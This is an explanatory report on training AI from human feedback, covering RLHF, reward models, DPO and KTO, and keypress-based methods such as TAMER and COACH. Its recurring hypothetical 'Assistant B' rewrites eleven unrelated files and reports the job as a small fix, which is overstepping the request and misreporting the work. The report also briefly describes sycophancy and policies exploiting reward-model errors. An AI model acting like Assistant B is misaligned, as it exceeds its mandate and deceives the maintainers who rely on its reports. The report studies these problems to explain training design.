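# Learning from human preferences and evaluative feedback in AI training

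## Why train on human judgment when a task's success can be tested?

Methods for learning from human preferences train AI systems on people's judgments of what those systems do. A person might pick the better of two answers, press a key to approve of a robot's last move, or write a line about what went wrong. A training procedure then uses many such reactions to change the system's behaviour. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all used such methods. Developers also train models on tasks whose success a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or software that has to pass tests. A program checks faster and more cheaply than a person, so it is not obvious why developers would also pay for human judgments on these tasks.

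Suppose a company asks two coding assistants to repair its invoicing software, which prints the wrong due date in months with 31 days. The company has unit tests, short programs that run the software and compare its output with the right answer. Assistant A changes four lines in one file and reports that it corrected the date calculation and did not look at other code that handles dates. Assistant B also corrects the calculation, but it rewrites eleven unrelated files and describes the job as a small fix to the due date. Both assistants' work passes all the tests, but whoever maintains the software would much prefer A's.

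In training terms, each assistant is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a request. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by having it produce responses, giving each response a number called the reward, and making high-reward responses more probable. A reward that comes from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. If passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0, A and B both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favour A's way of working over B's. A policy with B's habits could therefore keep them through a great deal of such training.

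The maintainer's opinion of the two jobs is evaluative feedback, meaning a judgment of how good an output or action is rather than a demonstration of what to do. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more narrowly, for instant reactions to single decisions, and lists comparisons between two behaviours separately. A person who gives such judgments for training or evaluation is a rater (also called an annotator or labeller). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters judge a sample of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments as a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model.

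### What a test leaves out

Engineers usually use an automatic check when they can get one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, lists several advantages of these checks. A program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets the engineer reason about what the training is pushing towards. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy can exploit the errors in the approximation. The book advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, but concedes that this is mostly impractical for open-ended helpfulness.

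Automated checks can't reliably identify what is wrong with Assistant B's work. A script can count the files an assistant has changed and subtract points above some limit, but some bugs run through a dozen files, and a limit strict enough to stop B would also penalize legitimate fixes for those. B's edits are wrong because nobody asked for them, and someone has to read the request to decide what it covers. B's report is even harder to check. Each word of "a small fix to the due date" is defensible on its own, but the phrase as a whole will mislead a reader. Tone, clarity, tact and restraint are also hard to check with a script. Even in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to verify an outcome does not settle what to reward or by how much.

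Task success and evaluative judgment are different kinds of evidence. A test can establish whether an outcome succeeded, at least in the respects it checks. Judgment is an opinion about quality, so two competent people may disagree, and there is no answer key to settle it. The two kinds of evidence can also conflict, since a rater may well prefer a clear and courteous answer that is false, which is a good reason to keep the tests.

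The other argument for using judgment is that judging is often easier than doing. Zhang and colleagues compare the rater to a sports coach, who typically cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give helpful feedback. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, gives a similar reason why the method works on language models, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Judging a result can also be easier than specifying how to measure it. To train a robot to scramble an egg by ordinary reinforcement learning, someone has to write a formula that scores the scrambling from the robot's sensor readings. It is unclear what that formula would be, but most people can judge how well the scrambling is going by looking at the egg.

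This argument depends on the rater seeing the relevant evidence. A rater who reads the two reports but never opens the changed files will think Assistant B did a good job, and may even prefer its shorter report.

### From Tetris to InstructGPT

Programs learned from human approval and disapproval well before there were chatbots to train. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which people watched a program play Tetris and judged where it put each falling piece. Trainers were told to press "p" to approve or "n" to disapprove, more than once for emphasis, or to press nothing. After a keypress, the program compared the trainer's reaction with the one its model had predicted and used the difference to correct the model. It then chose the placement with the highest predicted approval. It did not calculate later rewards, on the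 theory that a trainer who disapproves of a placement has already considered where it leads.

In Tetris, which has an automatic score, training on human judgment produced faster early learning but a much lower final level of play than the best score-based method. Nine people, some of whom could not program a computer, trained Tetris-playing programs by giving them feedback. After two practice runs, their programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. An earlier method that learned from the game's score had reached about 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Knox and Stone also report that a genetic algorithm using the score had learned nothing in its first 500 games but was clearing 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the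 program further. In a second task, driving a simulated car up a hill, the instructions warned trainers not to settle for a car that was merely "good enough".

Eight years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to larger neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Raters watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. The researchers had found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. This kind of reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people can watch, so the researchers trained a separate network to predict the comparisons and used its scores as the reward. The predictions relied on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference.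 People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent that learned from 700 human comparisons, without seeing the true reward, did nearly as well as one trained on that reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard agent trained on the real score, because raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car. The standard agent rarely overtook by random exploration, so it had little to learn from.

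In the experiment people remember, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips one after another, landing upright, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The task had no score for backflips, so the comparisons were the only guide to what the researchers wanted. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for this experiment themselves, and the evidence that it worked is a video. A video is weaker evidence than a benchmark score, but it is hard to see what else could count when the task relied on people recognizing a backflip by sight.

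In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Summarisers were usually trained to imitate summaries written by people, but the researchers objected that this does not distinguish important mistakes from trivial ones. Training may penalise an invented fact no more than a different synonym. They gathered 64,832 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the summariser. Raters chose its summary over the Reddit user's 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation.

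Length accounts for some of this advantage, but not most of it. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which can hold more of the post. When the researchers controlled for length, the preference for their models' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points. Summaries from their larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), were still preferred about 65% of the time.

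In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to many kinds of requests. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, and called the result InstructGPT. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good responses, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model was trained on the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

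A test could not have replaced the raters in that project because few of the prompts were likely to have a fixed answer. Most came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and 45.6% of them asked for a piece of text, with another 11.2% asking for ideas. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied passage, where a fixed answer is most plausible, together made up 8%. As raters' approval rose, the model's scores fell on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss, without lowering raters' approval, by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the training.

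In some respects, the model people preferred was also more accurate. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The headline preference percentages still measure what a small group of contractors liked. In a preliminary check, contractors who had produced none of the training data showed about the same preference, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned the habits of particular raters.

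### The mix in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT took its reward from one source, a reward model trained on contractors' rankings. Developers now combine several. OpenAI described its own procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), which explained why it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. A model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then goes through reinforcement learning on a variety of reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Assistants A and B would tie on correctness but could score differently on the rest. The difference in their total reward would depend on the relative weights of the signals, which OpenAI says shape the trained model's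 behaviour but did not publish.

Research papers from 2026 describe a similar range. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* divides reinforcement learning on language models into training on human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a response should meet. It also lists style, consistency and length as qualities a developer might reward besides correctness, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft's AI team and Xiaomi. For the invoicing job, a rubric might include "changes only the files that the request concerns". Another model usually scores the response against the rubric, so rubric scores are a form of AI feedback.

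Rubrics are proposed as a middle ground between a test and an opinion. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which covers models that grade essays and comment on them, argues that a single right-or-wrong check is too coarse for judging comments, and that plain preferences are too subjective and encourage the policy to exploit them. Both objections are plausible, but the paper offers them as reasons for its design, not as measured results. Preference training also continues in forms that don't use a reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

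It is much harder to find out how much of each kind of feedback goes into a commercial model. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and says that many teams new to the work skip human data and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model. Large developers do buy human judgments, mostly from professional workforces, but outsiders rarely see the instructions those workers follow. A customer who notices that a coding assistant leaves unrelated files alone cannot tell from public records whether it learned this from paid raters, an AI judge or a script that counts changed files.

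## How do comparisons change a model's behaviour?

Suppose one model produced both invoicing repairs in two attempts at the same request. A hundred raters compare them, and 73 choose A, the small repair with the accurate report, while 27 choose B. Training has to use those votes to make the model more likely to work the way it did in A. RLHF first converts the votes into scores, then uses the scores to change the policy.

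### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 3 into 95%. Inverting it gives the gap that best fits a set of votes. If 73% of raters choose A, that gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

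A reward model learns its scores by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the raters' choices. For a single comparison the loss is:

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores gave to the rater's choice. If A and B have equal scores, the loss is 0.69 for every vote. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the loss is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, and the average over the hundred raters falls to 0.58. Widening the gap to 3 brings the loss for each A vote close to zero but raises it to 3.05 for each B vote, so the average climbs to 0.86. The 27 votes for B therefore keep the gap from growing much past 1.

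Datasets rarely contain a hundred votes on one pair. Anthropic's widely used public set of 170,000 conversations has two candidate final replies for each conversation and a label for the preferred one. The reward model has to use similar cases to estimate how other raters would have voted. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, so it can apply what it learned from thousands of other prompts to the invoicing job. Training on a comparison raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the model's scores had made the rater's choice less likely.

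Reward models' predictions of human preferences are far from perfect. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data, starting from ten different language models. Using the text alone, none reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best reached 0.84 when the researchers also supplied each response's length, a toxicity score, a marker for refusals and a measure of how closely the response matched the prompt. They attribute the difficulty to the labels, which record only which response the rater preferred, though the rater may have weighed correctness, safety, clarity and politeness.

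Some of that loss of information is avoidable. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early interface let raters mark how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-point scale, but that the researchers reduced these marks to a plain win or loss before training the reward model. He also warns that "chosen" means only that a response was better than the alternative, and both responses may have been wrong.

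### From scores to a new policy

The obvious next step would be to train the policy to produce whatever scores highest. But the policy could then exploit the reward model's errors (a later section covers how badly this can go). Developers therefore train the policy to maximise:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref, the reference policy, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the responses π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a single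 high-scoring answer.

The training program subtracts β·ln(π/π_ref) from the reward model's score for each response and uses the result as the reward in reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

The objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

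The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each new probability is the old one multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by the total of these products so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the model was equally likely to produce either. If A scores 1 point higher than B and β = 0.5, A becomes exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4, times as likely as B. A's probability rises from 50% to 7.4/8.4, or about 88%.

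The best policy still produces B 12% of the time because eliminating B would add more penalty than reward. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the objective is 0.50 when the policy stays at 50%. At 88% it is 0.72, after a penalty of 0.16. Always producing A would raise the reward to 1 but the penalty to 0.35, leaving 0.65.

The choice of β affects how closely the policy matches the split among raters. With β = 1 and the same equal start, the policy would produce A 73% of the time, exactly matching the raters. At 0.5 it would produce A 88% of the time, exaggerating their majority, and at 0.1 it would almost never produce B. The votes don't determine which of these is right. The report later takes up the separate question of whether a model should reflect a divided group of people or side with its majority.

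The starting model also matters, because the formula multiplies the old odds. If the model had been ten times as likely to produce B as A, the same training would raise the probability of A from 9% to about 42%. B would remain the more common response, even though 73% of raters prefer A.

Real training only approximates this solution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that PPO gets close to it when the network is flexible enough and training runs nearly to convergence. They describe the ideal result as a reweighting of the original model's responses towards those with high scores. Any trait that is unusually common among the high scorers will therefore become more common in the trained model, whether or not raters meant to reward it. (Notation varies between papers. Shapira and colleagues write the weight on the penalty as 1/β, so a larger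 β in their formulas means a stronger push.)

### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(x,y) = β·ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the total from the division step, a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. Fortunately the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the ideal one, gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

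−ln σ( β·ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β·ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Every quantity here is a probability that one of the two language models already assigns to a response, so there is no need to train a reward model or have the policy generate responses during training. Training adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit the raters' existing comparisons.

DPO gives the same result in the invoicing example. At the start, π equals π_ref, so the implied gap is 0 and the loss on each vote is 0.69, as it was for the reward model. When A reaches 88%, the implied gap is 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.12), which is about 1 and corresponds to 73% of the votes. The average loss is lowest there, so DPO would settle at 88%.

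Each DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The update is weighted by how wrong the policy's implied scores are. The weight is 0.5 when the scores are tied, 0.73 when the rejected response leads by 1, and 0.27 when the chosen response leads by 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Even with it, the loss can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster, because the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. The lost probability then goes to responses that no rater has compared.

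DPO appeals to engineers because it is convenient. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can greatly affect the policy, while DPO resembles ordinary supervised learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as less complex and more stable to train. Neither point shows whether DPO produces a better model than training with a reward model does.

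In their own tests, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO as good as PPO or better. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's output to the reference summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and human judges chose DPO over PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. When both models summarised news articles, a task neither had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The PPO-trained model the researchers took from elsewhere did no better than an untrained one, so they used a stand-in for PPO that generated 128 replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this stand-in. These tests were run in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters, by the researchers who invented DPO, so they are weak evidence about which method suits a large model now.

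RLHF and DPO share the same ideal solution, but they learn from different text. In the usual form of RLHF, the policy keeps writing new responses and the reward model scores them. Basic DPO learns only from the pairs in the dataset. If the coding model habitually rewrites unrelated files, as in job B, but the comparisons came from other models that never did this, DPO has no rejected example of the habit to make less likely. During reinforcement learning, the habit would at least appear in the model's responses and receive a score, although the reward model would have to judge something outside its training data.

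Developers like to collect comparisons on responses from the model they are training, or from a closely related one. Lambert calls such data "on-policy", though he uses the term more loosely than reinforcement learning researchers do, since the data can come from earlier versions in the same model family. Meta gathered the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, so later comparisons could reflect how the model had changed. Lambert thinks on-policy data is particularly important, but he concedes that the need for it is "not well documented". Rafailov and colleagues offered a partial remedy for people using somebody else's comparisons. They first train the reference model on the chosen responses, which makes it more likely to produce text similar to that in the dataset.

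After training, a separate reward model can still rank new responses or filter data, and, as Oprea and Bâra note, people can audit it independently of the policy. A DPO-trained policy defines an implicit score for every response, but computing that score requires both the policy and its reference model.

### Learning from one response at a time

Comparisons are harder to collect than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, because someone has to produce two responses and show both to a rater. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for these single-response labels. The initials stand for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. The theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to feel the losses more.

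KTO starts from the same log ratio as DPO, s = ln(π/π_ref), and compares it with a reference point, z₀, that estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved. The losses are:

for a good response: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(s − z₀))]

for a bad response: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U control how much good and bad examples count. If β and λ_D are both 1 and training has doubled the probability of a good response, its s is ln 2. Its loss has then dropped from one half to one third if z₀ is still 0, but is still one half if z₀ has also risen to ln 2. To lower the loss, the policy therefore has to learn what distinguishes good responses from text in general. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt, averaging the log ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero.

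Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. The two methods performed comparably on models that had first had supervised training. Without that training, KTO did significantly better on Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, partly because models trained with DPO tended to produce rambling text, but the methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia family. With another 7-billion-parameter model, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5.

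KTO also works when the numbers of good and bad examples are unbalanced. When training the 7-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of a bad one. The resulting model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full set. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO and cites its tolerance of unbalanced labels.

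Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of these labels by splitting comparisons in two, calling the winner good and the loser bad, rather than by collecting real thumbs-up or thumbs-down judgments. They admit this is naive. If Lambert is right that "chosen" only means better than the alternative, some of the responses labelled good were bad. In a stricter test, they kept one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model trained on this smaller set won 63.1% of comparisons against reference answers and the DPO model won 60.0%, but each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so this is better evidence that KTO matches DPO than that it beats it.

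Another experiment in the same paper raises doubts about how much the fine detail of scores contributes. The researchers ran a simplified form of PPO without a reward model, giving every preferred response +1 and every rejected one −1. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama. However, none of the preference methods in that experiment added much to supervised training for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the simplified PPO could match DPO at those sizes without improving the model much.

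Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for KTO. They prove that the ideal DPO policy can favour the response that only a minority of raters preferred, as in the earlier case where the model started out ten times more likely to produce B and ended with A at 42%. Under KTO's default weights, an update always moves probability from the minority's response towards the majority's. This is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because DPO had also raised A, from 9%, and the RLHF formula gives the same 42%. KTO also nearly ignores examples whose implied scores are extreme, which protects it from some mislabelled data (the next section deals with noisy labels) but may make it skip correct examples that are hard to learn. The researchers conclude that no loss is best in every case.

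### What the votes leave open

Comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant. Adding 100 to the score of every possible response to the invoicing request leaves the gap between A and B at 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same votes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy also stays the same. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but this is a convention and isn't based on the raters' votes.

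The missing constant doesn't affect a choice between two answers to the same request. It matters when someone uses the score for another purpose, such as passing a job to a human engineer whenever the best available response scores below 2. Raters who only said which repair was better never said whether either was good enough to send to a customer. If both repairs had broken the software, 73 of the hundred might still have chosen A. A good-or-bad label does show whether a response is good enough, provided that a person gave it to a single response and nobody derived it from a comparison.

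Votes are also a poor guide to how much is at stake. Suppose 99 of 100 raters prefer an invoice with its heading spelled correctly to one with a typo, and 99 of 100 prefer a coding assistant that leaves the customer records alone to one that deletes them. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap to both, ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If β = 0.5 and the two responses start out equally likely, training would cut the worse one to roughly one in 9,800 in each case. That rate is low enough for typos but may be far too high for deleting records. If the raters are unanimous, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The final gap then depends on when training stops and on what the reward model learned from other comparisons.

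The model infers the size of a difference from how often people disagree about it, but people can agree completely about a trivial difference. A 73% vote is also ambiguous, because it could come from a hundred people who are each a little unsure or from two camps with firm and opposite views. A later section covers what training should do about the camps.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this missing information changes the right decision. An agent can play safe and receive 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the agent should gamble, because it gains 0.5 on average. If the win is worth 9, it should play safe, because the gamble loses 0.5 on average. But a person who always prefers the larger outcome will rank the win first, the safe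 result second and the loss last in both cases, so the two cases can't be distinguished by any number of perfectly consistent choices between those outcomes. Somewhat inconsistent choices could distinguish them if people made more mistakes when the difference was small. A more direct remedy is to ask people which decision was better, since someone who knows the odds and the amounts would answer differently at 9 and at 11.

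### Judging decisions or adding up rewards

For agents that act over many steps, it matters a great deal whether raters judge results or decisions. Christiano and colleagues, working on robots and Atari games, assumed that a person comparing two clips prefers the one in which the agent collects more total reward. Knox and colleagues call this total the clip's partial return, and argue that people judge the agent's decisions instead.

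Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every block it drives, and its destination is five blocks away. In one clip it drives two blocks towards the destination, and in another it drives two blocks in the wrong direction. The van loses 2 points in both clips, so a model based on partial return predicts that people will be evenly split, but almost anyone would choose the first clip.

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far an agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. From five blocks away, the best possible total is −5. After two blocks in the right direction, the van has lost 2 points and has three blocks to go, so a total of −5 is still possible and the regret is 0. After two blocks in the wrong direction, it has lost 2 points and has seven blocks to go, so the best possible total is −9 and the regret is 4. With this difference of 4, the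 logistic function predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip. When outcomes depend on chance, regret is based on a decision's average result, so buying a lottery ticket is still a mistake even in the clip where the ticket wins.

Partial return can even allow a reward that reverses the goal. If 2 points are added to the reward for every block, driving one block earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted votes don't change and the comparisons can't rule out the new reward. A van trained on it would avoid its destination and drive around for ever. Researchers have often worked around this by making every attempt last the same number of steps. Regret doesn't have this problem, because the added points change which moves are best and therefore the predicted votes.

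To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers first learned to steer a van around a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had small effects. Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed workers who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 judgments from 50 people remained. The regret model predicted these judgments with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically assigned a probability of 57% to the choice a person made, and the partial return model 54%. The regret model was therefore more accurate, but neither model predicted individual judgments well.

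With small sets of judgments, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial return model. With larger sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, though regret nearly always did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of judgments specifically to help partial return, which had done worse without it than a van moving at random. The experiment used only one small grid, and the workers had learned its rewards before they judged anything.

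Methods built on partial return have often worked, which is puzzling if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. When preferences follow regret, training produces something closer to an advantage function, which gives the best action in any situation a value of 0 and every worse action a negative value based on how much it reduces long-run reward. Developers then treat these values as rewards. This mistake is mostly harmless because an agent that maximises their total will choose the best action every time. But it wastes effort, since the agent could skip reinforcement learning and pick the action with the highest value.

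Learned values contain errors, however, and it is dangerous when those errors add up to a gain around a loop. Suppose the van's model gives a total of +0.1 to driving around a block and back to the same corner, although the true total can't be more than 0. An agent that adds up rewards can circle that block indefinitely and collect 0.1 each time. An agent that only picks the best-looking action at each corner might still take a wrong turn, but it keeps no running total that circling could increase.

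Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. RLHF usually treats a whole reply as a single action and ignores what happens later in the conversation, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward for that reply alone. A rater might prefer a reply that asks which invoices are wrong over one that guesses, even though asking fixes nothing by itself. If the score is an advantage, the rater has already counted the better repair that the question will lead to, so training can safely ignore later turns. TAMER, the Tetris system, relied on the same idea. But raters must be able to recognise a good decision, and someone judging the third message of a long coding session may have little idea where the best continuation would lead.

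## What can people tell a model besides which answer is better?

A vote for Assistant A's repair doesn't record why the maintainer preferred it, though she could probably explain. She might object to B's eleven rewritten files, to the report that called them a small fix, or to both. Instead of voting, she could have scored B's code and report separately, highlighted the misleading phrase, or pressed a stop button when B opened the second file. These signals differ in how much of her time they take and how a developer can use them in training.

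### Reacting while the agent works

TAMER, the Tetris system, learned from keypresses while it played. Knox and Stone had it describe each move by a list of numerical features, multiply each feature by a weight, and add up the results to predict the trainer's reaction. After a keypress, it adjusted the weights:

new weights = old weights + step size × (reaction − prediction) × features

If the program predicted an approval of 0.2 for a move and the trainer pressed the approval key once, for +1, the error was 0.8, and the program raised its predicted approval of similar moves. If the trainer pressed nothing, the predictions stayed the same, because the trainer might have looked away or stopped training. The program also didn't need to experiment at random, because a trainer who kept disapproving of a move eventually pushed its predicted approval below that of another move, which the program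 then tried.

In the second task, the car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for people to judge single actions. Knox and Stone assumed that each keypress was a response to what the car had done 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and spread the credit over the roughly three actions in that window. Nineteen people trained cars this way. For the first five attempts, their cars did better on average than a standard agent that learned from the true reward and had been tuned for performance over 20 attempts. After that, the two were about equal. Training also took little time. Knox and Stone told people in the Tetris experiment to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of real training.

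Keypresses are harder to interpret than this suggests, because people's standards depend on what they have seen the learner do. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to +50, with labels for praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock. The dog followed a script. In its first two runs, it cut through the green squares, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third run, every dog took the detour. Workers rated the first step of that run +9.8 on average if their dog had previously cut through the green squares, −10.8 if it had taken the best route, and −18.3 if it had already taken the detour.

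MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people compare an action with what the learner usually does. They model this with an advantage function:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the long-run reward for behaving as usual from the start. This advantage function compares an action with usual behaviour, so it can be positive, unlike the previous section's, which compared actions with the best one available. If cutting through the green is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10, the detour has an advantage of +5 for a dog that always cuts through the green and −5 for a dog that always takes the best route. People's behaviour doesn't match this perfectly, since a dog that always takes the detour should get 0 for it, but the workers punished that dog.

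COACH, the learning method in the same paper, uses the trainer's signal f in place of a calculated advantage. It changes the policy's parameters, θ, by:

Δθ = α · f · ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here α is a step size, and the last term is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Praise therefore always strengthens an action. In TAMER, praise can weaken it. Suppose a trainer has praised a robot for staying still with a burst of keypresses, so that the predicted approval is 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. One more press, worth 1, falls 4 short of the prediction. With a step size of 0.6, the prediction for staying drops to 2.6, below the prediction for moving forward, so the robot moves. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure with a real robot, which correctly stayed still near a ball but moved once they rewarded it for staying.

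With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, from a trainer who used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. The +4 button gave credit to a long run of earlier actions, so the trainer could teach the robot to follow a pink ball, use the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and press +4 when it arrived. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at another that combined separately trained parts. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how COACH worked, so the trial is weak evidence of how a novice would do.

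Trainers also differ in what they mean by silence. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some people praised correct actions and ignored wrong ones, while others mostly used punishment. In another experiment, researchers gave trainers different instructions to change what silence meant, and the learner did well only if it interpreted silence accordingly. The dog experiment suggests a similar problem for coding assistants. A maintainer who is used to an assistant rewriting eleven unrelated files may praise it for rewriting only five. If a developer stores that praise as a permanent label, training on it later could lead a better assistant to rewrite five unrelated files.

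### Scoring separate qualities

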